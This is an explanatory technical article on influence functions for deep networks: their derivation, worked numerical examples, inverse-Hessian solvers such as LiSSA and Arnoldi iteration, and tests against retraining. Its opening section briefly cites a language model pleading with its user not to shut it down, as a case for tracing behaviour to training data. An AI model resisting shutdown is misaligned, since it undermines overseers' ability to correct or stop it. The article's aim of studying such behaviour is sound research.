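# Influence functions for deep networks: how they are approximated and what the approximations measure

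## Leave-one-out retraining and the influence formula

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples counted slightly more or less, without retraining the model. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, largely to find data points with an outsized effect on an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to deep neural networks, and researchers have since used it on language models with tens of billions of parameters.

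Work on influence functions tries to find out which training examples made a model do what it did. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the example of a language model that begs its user not to shut it down. The model may be splicing together passages from its training text, or it may be generalizing from something more abstract. The output is consistent with both explanations, but a list of the training passages that contributed most to it would be evidence for one or the other.

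### From retraining to a derivative

A model has parameters $\theta$, the adjustable numbers that training sets. For a training example $z$, the loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on $z$ with those parameters. Training searches for the parameters that minimize the average loss over all $n$ examples:

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta).$$

Let $\hat\theta$ be the minimizer. The gradient $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ is the vector of first derivatives of the loss on $z$, and points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ at $\hat\theta$. It describes curvature, which is how steeply the average loss climbs as the parameters move away from $\hat\theta$ in each direction.

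The direct way to measure what $z$ contributed is leave-one-out retraining: delete $z$, train again, and see what changed. This costs a full training run for every example, which is out of the question for a large model with millions of them. The way around the cost is to treat the weight of $z$ as a dial that turns smoothly. Add a small multiple of the loss on $z$ to the training objective and let the minimizer move:

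$$\theta(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\; J(\theta)+\epsilon\,L(z,\theta).$$

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) calls this map from the weight $\epsilon$ to the resulting parameters the response function. At $\epsilon=0$, it gives the parameters of the trained model. At $\epsilon=-1/n$, the extra term cancels the contribution of $z$ to the average, so this is equivalent to deleting $z$. (The remaining sum is still multiplied by $1/n$ rather than $1/(n-1)$, but a constant factor does not change where the minimum is.) The influence function is the slope of the response function at $\epsilon=0$. Following the tangent line from $0$ to $-1/n$ gives an estimate of the effect of deletion.

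The slope comes out of the condition that the gradient is zero at a minimum. For every $\epsilon$ near zero,

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon))=0.$$

Differentiate both sides with respect to $\epsilon$:

$$\left[\nabla^2 J(\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla^2 L(z,\theta(\epsilon))\right]\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon))=0.$$

At $\epsilon=0$ the second term in the bracket vanishes and the first becomes $H$, so

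$$\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The inverse Hessian converts the gradient of the loss at $z$ into a change in the parameters. For a gradient of a given size, the change is larger in directions where the average loss curves gently and smaller where it curves sharply. Koh and Liang describe the Hessian as the resistance of the other training points.

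Usually the parameters themselves are of no interest, and what matters is some query $q$, the test input or output under investigation. The chain rule carries the result over to the loss on $q$:

$$\frac{d}{d\epsilon}L(q,\theta(\epsilon))\bigg|_{\epsilon=0}=-\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

This number is the influence score of $z$ on $q$. Any other differentiable output, such as a log-probability or the difference between two log-probabilities, can replace the query's loss.

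The Hessian takes the most computation, but dropping it and keeping only the product of the two gradients can give a training example's influence the wrong sign. Koh and Liang show this with a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without $H^{-1}$, every training 7 appears to help the model classify a test 7 and every training 1 appears to hurt, because pixel values are never negative and so neither is the inner product of two images. With the Hessian included, many of the harmful training images turn out to be 7s.

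Authors use different sign conventions for influence scores, and confusing two of them reverses the ranking of examples. The score above measures the effect of giving $z$ more weight, so $z$ helps if its score is negative, meaning that more weight on it lowers the query's loss. Multiplying the score by $-1/n$ predicts the effect of deleting $z$. Bae and colleagues subtract $\epsilon L(z,\theta)$ from the objective instead of adding it, so their derivative has no minus sign and deletion corresponds to $\epsilon=+1/n$. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, include the factor $1/n$ in the perturbation, so deletion corresponds to $\epsilon=-1$. They also leave the minus sign out of the score, which gives helpful examples positive scores. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, also write the product without the minus sign, although they describe it as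 the effect of giving an example more weight.

### A worked example with four numbers

Fitting a single number $\theta$ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 under the loss $(\theta-x)^2/2$ gives the mean, 4, as the minimizer. The loss on each point $x$ has gradient $\theta-x$ and second derivative 1, so $H=1$.

For the point 10, the gradient at the fit is $4-10=-6$, so the slope of the response function is $+6$, and giving 10 more weight raises the fit. Deleting the point corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/4$, which gives a predicted change of $-1.5$ and a predicted fit of 2.5. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2. The formula also underestimates the change from deleting each of the other three points, but by less.

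| Point removed | Gradient at the fit | Predicted fit | Fit after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4.75 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 4.50 | 4.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.25 | 4.33 |
| 10 | −6 | 2.50 | 2.00 |

The formula gets the direction of every change right but underestimates its size by the same proportion each time, because it omits the term that vanished from the bracket at $\epsilon=0$. Each of the four points contributes a quarter of the total curvature of 1, so removing 10 reduces the curvature to 3/4. The same push of 1.5 then moves the fit by $1.5/0.75=2$, which is the correct change. The influence formula keeps the curvature at 1 and therefore predicts a change of only 1.5. Koh and Liang's derivation includes the missing curvature at an intermediate step but drops it as a higher-order term. Newton-step corrections restore it.

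We can check this explanation by replacing the 10 with a second 2 instead of deleting it, which keeps the number of points, and so the total curvature, the same. The formula then predicts a shift of $-(2+6)/4=-2$ and so a fit of 2, which is exactly the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 2.

The gap shrinks quickly as the dataset grows. For a mean, the error of the formula is the size of the gradient divided by $n(n-1)$. That is 0.5 here, and about two billionths for the same gradient in a dataset of 55,000 points. Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) prove a general version in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*. If the loss is smooth, the Hessian is safely invertible and the gradients of individual examples stay bounded, then the error in predicting the removal of any fixed number of examples falls in proportion to $1/n^2$. So the lost curvature matters little when someone removes a single example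 from a large, well-behaved problem, but it matters more when they remove many at once.

Going from parameters to a query's loss adds another linearization. Suppose the query is the value 2. Its loss at the fit is $(4-2)^2/2=2$ and its gradient is 2, so the influence score of the training point 10 is $-2\times1\times(-6)=12$, and the predicted change in loss from deleting that point is $-3$. The predicted loss is therefore $-1$, which is impossible for a squared error. The actual loss after retraining is 0.

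Adding a copy of an example also doesn't have exactly the opposite effect of removing it. A second copy of 10 raises the mean by 1.2, to 5.2, while deleting the 10 lowers it by 2. Both changes rank the four points in the same order here, but Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, find that this does not hold in general. They fitted a logistic regression to pictures of clothing and computed the effects of deletion and of extra weight without the linear formula. The two rankings of training examples diverged as the amount of extra weight changed.

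### Statistical origins

The jackknife is an old statistical procedure that recomputes an estimate with each observation left out in turn. In 1972 Jaeckel proposed an infinitesimal jackknife, which changes each observation's weight by a tiny amount instead. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), Hampel treated an estimator as a function of the whole distribution of the data. He studied its first derivative, the influence curve, which describes how the estimate changes when a tiny amount of probability is added at a particular value. *Machine Learning Assessment* (2019) explains that applying the influence curve to the observed sample in place of the unknown true distribution yields the infinitesimal jackknife.

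Cook and Weisberg turned these ideas into diagnostics for regression in papers and a book between 1977 and 1982, and Koh and Liang cite the book for the formula. Cook (1986) wrote that the influence curve, which needs a suitable function of the true distribution, "may be more of a hindrance than a help" for diagnosing a particular dataset. The distinction between the theoretical curve and the effects in a particular dataset matters less for large samples, because leave-one-out effects converge to influence functions as $n$ grows, a classical result that *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) restates. The early applications were tiny by today's standards. One of Cook and Weisberg's experiments had 24 data points and 10 parameters, so it was easy to check the results by retraining.

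### Three assumptions and how deep networks break them

The derivation assumes that the training objective has a unique optimum, that training has reached it, and that the Hessian there is positive definite (the loss curves upward in every direction) and therefore invertible. Deep networks generally meet none of these conditions. Li and colleagues used logistic regression with a penalty on large weights for their controlled experiments because it meets all of them once the optimizer has converged.

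The classical setting has a single optimum, but a network with more parameters than training examples can fit its data equally well in many ways. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters but not the network's behaviour. The solution training finds depends on where it starts, so "the model trained without $z$" can refer to more than one model. Cold-start retraining begins from the original random initialization, while warm-start retraining begins from the trained parameters. With a single optimum both end in the same place, but in a network they can end far apart. This can happen even when the loss is a simple quadratic with a flat valley, because gradient descent settles at the point in the valley nearest its start. Bae and colleagues point out that the influence formula is a local expansion around the trained parameters, so it relates more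 closely to warm-start retraining.

The influence formula assumes that training reached an optimum, where the gradient is zero. Practitioners stop training early to save computing time or avoid overfitting, so the gradient is not zero. If someone then deletes an example and resumes training, most of the change in the parameters may have nothing to do with that example, because the parameters would have moved anyway. The small convolutional network in Koh and Liang's tests had not converged after 500,000 iterations, and another 500,000 lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Other kinds of models have the same problem. When Giordano and colleagues clustered gene-expression data, simpler optimizers often stopped at points with fairly large gradients. The approximation does not apply at such points in theory, and they found that it did not work very well there in practice.

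The influence formula requires an invertible, positive-definite Hessian, but the loss surface of a network has directions that are almost flat and some that curve downward. If a direction is exactly flat, the Hessian has no inverse. Along a nearly flat direction, the formula divides by a number close to zero and predicts a very large parameter change. Along a direction that curves downward, it predicts a change with the wrong sign. Even small models have this problem. Hong and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons on 8-by-8-pixel images and found that the Hessian was typically singular or close to it, so they could not use its inverse as a reference. They instead discarded every direction with curvature below $10^{-4}$ in magnitude.

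The more common remedy is damping, which adds a positive constant to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it. This makes the inversion possible, but the result no longer estimates the original quantity. Bae and colleagues argue that the damped formula instead approximates the proximal Bregman response function, in which the model stays near its current predictions and parameters. Some recent users of influence functions have adjusted their claims accordingly. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which studies grammar in language models, treats a score as the response of the model's grammatical preferences to extra weight on a sentence, and explicitly not as a direct prediction of retraining without it.

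### Pearson, Spearman and the linear datamodeling score

Theory no longer guarantees that the scores match retraining, so researchers have to check, and most report a correlation between predicted and actual changes. The Pearson correlation measures how close the pairs of values lie to a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. It does not depend on how steep the line is, so in the four-number example it is exactly 1 even though every predicted change is a quarter too small. A few extreme examples can also dominate the correlation.

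The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation computed on ranks instead of values. It suits the common use of influence scores, which is to select the highest-ranked examples. The two correlations can differ widely. Bae and colleagues deleted 20 randomly chosen training images, one at a time, and compared influence estimates for the image classifier VGG13 with the results of cold-start retraining. The Pearson correlation was 0.45 and the Spearman correlation was −0.07. Neither figure is precise with only 20 points, and when a paper reports only one of the two correlations, readers can't tell whether the other agrees.

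Deleting a single example often changes a network very little, so newer work tends to delete many. The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced, works as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing a fixed fraction of it, such as half.
2. Train a model from scratch on each subset and record its output on the query.
3. Predict each of these outputs by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
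4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted and the recorded outputs, and average over queries.

The third step assumes that the effects of individual examples add, but two examples might matter only in combination. Influence functions are additive because a first-order approximation in the example weights is a sum of one term per example. Other methods, such as Shapley values, take additivity as an axiom.

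In the example of the four numbers, there are six ways to keep two of them. For the pair 1 and 2, the influence formula predicts a fit of 2.75, while the true mean is 1.5. For the pair 3 and 10, it predicts 5.25, while the true mean is 6.5. These predictions are poor, but they put all six pairs in the right order, so the LDS, with the fit as the output, is a perfect 1. A high LDS is evidence that a method can order large random subsets by their effect on a query, which is a weaker result than measuring how much any one example matters.

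Randomness in training adds noise to the recorded outputs, so Hong and colleagues train on every subset with several random seeds and average the results before computing the correlation. For a dataset of 1,617 small images, they used 100 subsets and 50 seeds, or 5,000 trained models for each setting. Park and colleagues put the minimum lower, at 100 to 500 models, because the average over many queries stabilizes fairly quickly. Even that many training runs would be infeasible for a large language model.

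## Computing influence with Hessian-vector products

The influence formula contains the inverse of the Hessian, and for most networks the Hessian is far too big to build. The Hessian of a model with $p$ parameters has $p^2$ entries. Computing it over $n$ examples takes $O(np^2)$ operations, and inverting it takes $O(p^3)$. The logistic regression that Koh and Liang tested on handwritten digits had 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has 61 million entries, which fit in a laptop's memory. The Hessian of an image classifier with 25 million parameters has 625 trillion entries, which take up 2.5 petabytes at four bytes each.

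But the formula only needs the product of $H^{-1}$ and a gradient, which is a vector of $p$ numbers. Some methods find this vector by multiplying $H$ by a series of trial vectors. Each multiplication takes little compute and doesn't require constructing $H$.

### Multiplying by a matrix without building it

The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$:

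$$Hv=\frac{d}{dr}\nabla J(\hat\theta+rv)\bigg|_{r=0}=\nabla_\theta\left(\nabla J(\theta)^{\top}v\right)\bigg|_{\theta=\hat\theta}.$$

We evaluate the right-hand side by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with the fixed vector $v$ to get a single number, and differentiating that number. For example, the gradient of the function $a^2b$ is $(2ab,\,a^2)$. With $v=(1,0)$, the dot product is $2ab$, and its derivatives $(2b,\,2a)$ are the first column of the Hessian, which we get without computing the second column.

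Pearlmutter published a general algorithm for Hessian-vector products in 1994. For one training example, it takes about as long as computing a gradient, typically $O(p)$. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, instead approximate the product by shifting the parameters slightly in both directions along $v$ and comparing the network's outputs. This takes three forward passes and one backward pass, and their code runs on language models with 7 billion parameters.

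The order of multiplication matters too. The score has a gradient on either side of $H^{-1}$, and starting from the training example's side would mean a new solve for every training example. Koh and Liang start from the query. They compute

$$s_q=H^{-1}\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)$$

once, and the score of any training example $z$ is then the dot product $-s_q^{\top}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. One solve serves the whole training set. The dot products still require the gradient of every training example, which amounts to a full pass over the data. As Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, point out, this can be a substantial part of the total cost when the aim is to search a dataset for its most influential examples.

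### Conjugate gradients

Finding $H^{-1}v$ is the same as minimizing a quadratic function of a vector $t$:

$$H^{-1}v=\arg\min_t\;\tfrac12\,t^{\top}Ht-v^{\top}t.$$

The gradient of this function is $Ht-v$, which is zero exactly when $t=H^{-1}v$. If $H$ is positive definite, the function is a bowl with a single lowest point, and any method that rolls downhill will get there. Conjugate gradients is a particularly quick one:

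1. Start at $t=0$ and move in the steepest downhill direction, as far as the lowest point along that line.
2. Compute the new downhill direction, and correct it so that moving along it does not undo the progress already made.
3. Move to the lowest point along the corrected direction, and repeat.

Suppose a model has two directions, with curvatures 0.5 and 0.01, and the query's gradient has a component of 1 along each. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian gives $(1/0.5,\,1/0.01) = (2,\,100)$. Starting from zero, the conjugate gradient method reaches $(3.92,\,3.92)$ after one step and $(2,\,100)$ after two. With $p$ parameters, it needs up to $p$ steps for an exact answer, but a good approximation usually takes far fewer.

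Each step is slow because it multiplies by the full Hessian, which takes $O(np)$ time to go through all $n$ training examples. Estimating the product from a small random sample doesn't work well, because the correction in the second step relies on $H$ staying the same throughout. According to Wang and colleagues, most researchers in the area prefer a different solver because this one handles random samples poorly.

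### LiSSA

The preferred solver comes from a paper about training models faster. Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, wanted a cheap version of Newton's method, which multiplies each gradient by an inverse Hessian before taking a step. Their algorithm, LiSSA (linear time stochastic second-order algorithm), starts from the geometric series. For a number $a$ between 0 and 2,

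$$\frac1a=1+(1-a)+(1-a)^2+(1-a)^3+\dots$$

The same holds for a matrix whose eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 2, with $I-H$ in place of $1-a$. The running total obeys a simple recursion, $u_j=v+(I-H)u_{j-1}$, and at each step a single random example can stand in for the whole dataset. Koh and Liang use it as follows:

1. Set $u_0=v$, where $v$ is the query's gradient.
2. Draw a training example at random and multiply that example's own Hessian by $u_{j-1}$.
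3. Set $u_j$ to $v+u_{j-1}$ minus this product.
4. Continue for $t$ steps and keep the last vector.
5. Repeat the whole run $r$ times with new random draws, and average the results.

The draws are independent, so on average the result equals what the full Hessian would have given after the same number of steps. One query takes $O(np+rtp)$ time, where the first term is for the dot products and the second is for the solve. Agarwal and colleagues considered only convex problems in which each example's Hessian has a simple form that makes the product fast to compute. Pearlmutter's algorithm doesn't require that form, so the method could be extended to neural networks.

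The user has to scale the loss so that the series converges. If some direction has a curvature of 3, the terms are 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on, and the series diverges. Koh and Liang assume that no single example has a curvature above 1 in any direction. Where this fails, they multiply the loss by a small constant, which doesn't move the minimum, and correct for the constant at the end. For linear models with bounded inputs, a formula gives a safe constant. For other models, they tune it until the series converges. Too small a constant slows the recursion because it reduces the curvature in every direction.

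A footnote in their paper recommends drawing a small batch of examples at each step instead of a single one for stability, especially with non-convex models, and this choice matters a good deal.

### Stopping early acts like damping

In the two-direction example, 100 steps of the recursion give a total of 2.00 for the curvature of 0.5, which is correct to many decimal places, but only 63.8 for the curvature of 0.01, where the correct answer is 100. Each step multiplies the remaining error by one minus the curvature, so the error halves every step in the steep direction and shrinks by only 1% in the flat one. The flat direction takes 458 steps to get within 1% of the correct answer, and would take about 4,600 if its curvature were 0.001.

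Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, describe what an unfinished sum computes. If $K$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$ the scaling constant, then

$$\alpha\sum_{j=0}^{K}(I-\alpha H)^j\approx\left(H+\frac{1}{\alpha K}I\right)^{-1}.$$

So stopping early is roughly the same as adding damping of $1/(\alpha K)$ and solving exactly. With no scaling and 100 steps the implied damping is 0.01:

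| Curvature | Exact inverse | Sum after 100 steps | Inverse with damping 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.96 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 63.8 | 50 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 96.1 | 90.9 |
| 0 | none | 101 | 100 |

The approximation is fairly loose around a curvature of 0.01, but it has the right shape. The weights of steep directions are almost unchanged, while all sufficiently flat directions get a weight of about 100. For example, two directions whose true inverses are 100 and 1,000 get weights of 63.8 and 96.1.

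According to Wang and colleagues, stopping the LiSSA sum early adds damping of $1/(\alpha K)$ to any damping $\lambda$ the user has already set. Two people who report the same $\lambda$ but stop after different numbers of steps have therefore computed different scores. Vicol and colleagues also show that damping is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared distance from the current parameters, which keeps them from moving far along flat directions when an example's weight changes. Stopping LiSSA early has a similar effect, even if the user didn't intend it.

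### Networks that have not reached a minimum

Both solvers need a positive-definite matrix, and the Hessian of a trained network usually isn't one. With a curvature of −0.1, the terms of the series grow by 10% at every step. Koh and Liang replace the loss around the trained parameters $\tilde\theta$ with a quadratic:

$$\tilde L(z,\theta)=L(z,\tilde\theta)+\nabla L(z,\tilde\theta)^{\top}(\theta-\tilde\theta)+\tfrac12(\theta-\tilde\theta)^{\top}(H+\lambda I)(\theta-\tilde\theta).$$

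They then compute influence for this quadratic as if it were the real loss. They add the damping $\lambda$ only if $H$ has negative eigenvalues, and $\lambda$ must be larger than the absolute value of the most negative one. Klochkov and Liu object that the negative Hessian eigenvalues of real networks are not necessarily small, so the damped matrix may still fail to be positive definite. This is one reason later work tends to replace $H$ with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which has no negative eigenvalues.

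Damping does nothing about the gradient that remains when training stops short of the minimum. Koh and Liang deal with this in an appendix. Let $g$ be the average gradient at $\tilde\theta$. Change the weight of $z$ by $\epsilon$ and take one Newton step, which is a jump to the lowest point of the local quadratic. Leaving out the small terms in $\epsilon g$ and $\epsilon^2$, the parameters move by

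$$-H^{-1}g-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\tilde\theta).$$

The first term is the progress the model would have made anyway, and it is the same whichever example changes weight. The second is the influence formula. Suppose that training on the earlier numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 stopped at 5 instead of reaching their mean of 4. The average gradient at 5 is 1, so the Newton step includes a move of −1 whichever point is deleted. The influence formula adds −1.25 for deleting the 10 and +1 for deleting the 1.

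This argument reasonably supports using influence scores to compare training examples with each other, since a constant shift doesn't change their order, but it gives less support for using any single score to predict what will happen to the model. It also covers only one Newton step near a minimum, whereas retraining takes thousands of small steps, and their path can depend on the data in other ways.

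### Koh and Liang's tests

Koh and Liang first compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining on a logistic regression model, trained with a penalty on large weights on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the standard MNIST dataset. This model meets the formula's assumptions, so the comparison tests only the linear approximation and the solver. They picked a test image that the model got wrong, found the 500 training images with the largest scores, positive or negative, and retrained without each of them in turn. With conjugate gradients, the predicted changes in the loss on the test image closely matched the actual changes.

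LiSSA was also accurate with 10 repeats of 5,000 steps. This takes 50,000 products, each with the Hessian of a single example, which is fewer than one step of conjugate gradients requires on this dataset. A single repeat was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

People often cite the second comparison, which used a convolutional network, as evidence that influence functions work in deep learning. The network had only 2,616 parameters and trained on a tenth of MNIST, because repeated retraining took a lot of compute. Training had not converged and the Hessian was not positive definite, so Koh and Liang added damping of 0.01. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

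That figure is less general than it looks, because the test covered only the 100 training images with the highest scores for the query and retrained from a warm start, for 30,000 steps. Choosing extreme predictions spreads the points out, which tends to raise a Pearson correlation, and it leaves out any image with a small score whose removal would have had a large effect. Because of the warm start, the result doesn't show how well the scores would predict a model trained from scratch without the image. A Pearson correlation also ignores constant shifts, so it would be just as high if the unconverged network had moved a long way for reasons unrelated to the deleted image. The result fits the argument in the appendix, but it comes from a favourable case. Basu and colleagues later reported worse agreement with retraining as networks get deeper and wider.

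Koh and Liang also tested a support vector machine, whose hinge loss has no useful second derivative. The loss consists of two straight pieces that meet at a corner, much like the ReLU units in many networks. Each piece has zero curvature, so the Hessian does not reflect how close an example is to the corner, and the scores greatly overestimated the effect of removing examples. Koh and Liang then kept the trained weights but computed the scores with a slightly rounded hinge. The correlation with retraining on the original loss rose to 0.95, again for the 100 most influential examples.

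Their spam experiment uses the scores in a way that doesn't depend on exact forecasts. They flipped a random 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 training emails and fitted a logistic regression to the emails. They ranked the emails by self-influence, the score of an example with itself as the query, which estimates how much worse the model would do on an email if that email had been left out of training. A mislabelled email tends to have high self-influence because nothing else in the data supports its label. Checking emails in this order repaired the dataset with less work than checking them by highest training loss or at random.

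### Arnoldi iteration

Self-influence takes away the advantage of one solve per query, because every training example becomes a query. With LiSSA that means thousands or millions of separate runs. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, pay for the curvature once and reuse it. They rely on Arnoldi iteration, a method from 1951 for finding the largest eigenvalues of a matrix from products with vectors:

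1. Multiply a random vector by $H$, estimated from a random batch of data.
2. Subtract whatever part of the result lies along the vectors found so far, rescale it to length 1, and multiply by $H$ again. Most of their experiments do this 200 times.
3. Write out how $H$ acts within the space that these vectors span. This is a matrix of about 200 by 200, which is easy to break down into eigenvalues and directions.
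4. Keep the directions whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value, often only 10 or 20 of them.
5. To score a pair of examples, find the components of both gradients along these directions, divide one set by the eigenvalues, and take the dot product.

The first four steps are run once per model. On a digit classifier with 800,000 parameters, they took about six minutes for 10 directions. Scoring then took 0.2 seconds, compared with 4,900 seconds for LiSSA with 10 steps. Schioppa and colleagues ran the method on an image model with 300 million parameters, where the first four steps took 15 hours.

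The saving comes from discarding most of the Hessian. In the two-direction example, keeping only the steeper direction gives $(2,\,0)$ instead of the exact $(2,\,100)$. Damping limits the weight of flat directions, but Arnoldi iteration with a few eigenvalues removes them entirely, even though the exact formula gives them the most weight.

Schioppa and colleagues argue that this reduces noise. Any practical estimate of $H$ contains errors, and dividing by a small eigenvalue magnifies them, so the variance of the result along a direction grows with the inverse square of its curvature. On a network small enough to compute the exact Hessian, their method found mislabelled digits better than the exact Hessian once they kept enough directions. They suggest that eigenvalues close to zero had degraded the exact inverse.

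Using curvature helped on some tasks but not on others. The table shows average precision at finding corrupted training examples, where 100 is a perfect ranking. The random projections compare gradients along random directions without using curvature.

| Task | Arnoldi iteration | Random projections |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled digits, 100 directions | 92.9 | 93.9 |
| Scrambled translations, 20 directions | 54.4 | 28.0 |

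On the digits, LiSSA scored 95.0 and TracIn scored 98.7. TracIn adds up dot products of gradients from several points during training and uses no Hessian. Finding bad labels is useful, but it is a poor test of the influence formula because a method can do it well without predicting the effect of retraining.

### When LiSSA converges

Many researchers had abandoned LiSSA because they found it slow, unreliable and hard to tune. *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) attributes its inaccuracy to random sampling. Klochkov and Liu had already determined when sampling causes problems. LiSSA's recursion is the same as stochastic gradient descent on the quadratic from the section on conjugate gradients, with the scaling constant as the learning rate, so they could adapt existing convergence theory.

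Their main finding is that the average over many runs can converge while the individual runs do not. Suppose that one training example in a hundred has a curvature of 50 and the others have none. The average curvature is 0.5, so the full-data recursion converges quickly to 2. But whenever a single-example run draws a high-curvature example, it multiplies the error by −49, and the expected squared error grows 25-fold per step. With batches of 100 examples, the expected squared error roughly halves at each step until it levels off at a value that depends on the sampling noise.

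For the Gauss-Newton Hessian, Klochkov and Liu turn this into settings that a user can calculate from the damping $\lambda$, the largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ and the trace (the sum of all the eigenvalues). They estimate the largest eigenvalue and the trace from Hessian-vector products with random vectors. The scaling constant $\eta$ should be $1/(\lambda_{\max} + \lambda)$, the batch size should be at least about twice the trace divided by $\lambda_{\max}$, and the number of steps should be around $2/(\eta\lambda)$.

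| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Scaling constant | Minimum batch | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 270 | 0.003 | 100 images | 150 |
| ResNet-50 | 470 | 0.002 | 5 images | 200 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 780 | 0.001 | 30 tokens | 500 |
| Llama 1, 7 billion | 1,600 | 0.0005 | 50 tokens | 1,000 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 5,600 | 0.0002 | 200 tokens | 2,000 |

For the language models, the batch consists of tokens, so a single passage of text is enough. On ResNet-18, ten averaged runs with batches of 10 images converged more slowly than one run with batches of 100, although both used the same amount of data.

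Klochkov and Liu compared influence values for the two image models with the proximal Bregman response function, which they computed by fine-tuning the model. For some training images the two sets of values agreed, and for others both were too close to zero to compare. In the remaining cases both were large and they disagreed, probably because fine-tuning had moved the model too far for a quadratic approximation to hold, which is an error a solver can't fix.

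The low step counts in the table assume damping of 5. By the same formula, ResNet-18 with damping of 0.01 would need about 67,000 steps. So LiSSA is practical on large models mainly when heavy damping has removed most of the differences between low-curvature directions.

Some evidence suggests that those differences matter. Klochkov and Liu suggest that in a language model the steep directions reflect features common to most text, such as sentence structure, and the flat ones reflect more specific content. They used a 1.3-billion-parameter model to compare 10 factual sentences and a paraphrase of each. Influence scores, which use the inverse Hessian, made unrelated sentences look less alike than raw gradients did, and made the paraphrases stand out more clearly. Twenty sentences are a small sample, and the interpretation of the steep and flat directions is speculative.

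Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test on two small image classifiers. They split the solution by curvature and computed the linear datamodeling score of each part. Leaving out the low-curvature directions made the predictions clearly worse. The score also kept rising long after the high-curvature directions had converged, as the solver slowly made progress on the low-curvature ones. This counts against keeping only the Hessian's top eigenvalues, at least when the goal is to predict the results of retraining rather than to find bad labels.

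Their own solver, ASTRA, speeds up convergence in the flat directions by multiplying each LiSSA step by a rough inverse of the curvature, taken from EK-FAC, a layer-by-layer approximation of the curvature. The approximation only has to be good enough to even out the curvatures, because the recursion corrects its errors. Ordinary LiSSA needed learning rates ranging from 0.01 to 1 across four datasets and was very sensitive to the choice. ASTRA used 0.01 on all four and usually converged in fewer than 200 steps.

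## Tests against retraining in image networks

Koh and Liang measured their correlation of 0.86 on a network with about 2,600 parameters. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence scores with retraining on networks ranging from a few neurons to ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.5 million parameters. They concluded that the scores are fairly accurate in shallow networks and often wrong in deep ones. Their paper started a dispute over whether the errors come from influence functions or from the retraining tests.

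### Iris and the exact Hessian

The smallest experiments used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers from three species, with four measurements each. The network was small enough that Basu and colleagues could compute its Hessian and invert it directly. They trained it for 60,000 steps to classify the species and took the test flower with the highest loss as the query. Then they removed the most influential sixth of the training flowers one at a time, retraining from a warm start for 7,500 steps after each removal.

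In a network with one hidden layer of five units, the Spearman correlation was 0.97 when the network was trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the parameters, and 0.508 when it was not. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, so damping of 0.001 had to be added, and the sizes of the predicted parameter changes were much further from the actual ones.

The correlation was also lower in larger networks. It fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the hidden layer's width grew from 8 to 50, and it had fallen considerably by a depth of eight layers. Each of these comparisons covers at most 25 flowers, so the difference between 0.82 and 0.56 is only about 1.7 standard errors, while the difference between 0.97 and 0.508 is about five.

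Basu and colleagues suggest several causes. A non-convex loss has many minima, so retraining may end up in a different one. High curvature may make the Taylor expansion behind the formula inaccurate. LiSSA may approximate the inverse-Hessian-vector product poorly. The shape of the loss surface also varies between architectures.

On Iris, correlations were low in the deeper networks even with the exact inverse. Using LiSSA instead lowered them only slightly, though by more in deeper networks, so solver error was fairly clearly not the main cause of the low correlations. It could still matter in a ResNet, where computing the exact answer for comparison is not feasible.

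The experiments provide less evidence about the Taylor expansion. Basu and colleagues measured its error by comparing the size of the predicted parameter change with the size of the change after retraining, but these can differ even if the loss is exactly quadratic. For example, if a direction has a curvature of 0.01 and the damping is 0.001, the formula predicts a move of 91% of the distance to the new minimum. Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 covers only 7% of that distance in 7,500 steps. Weight decay narrows this gap because it adds curvature in every direction, so it could improve the correlation without making the expansion more accurate.

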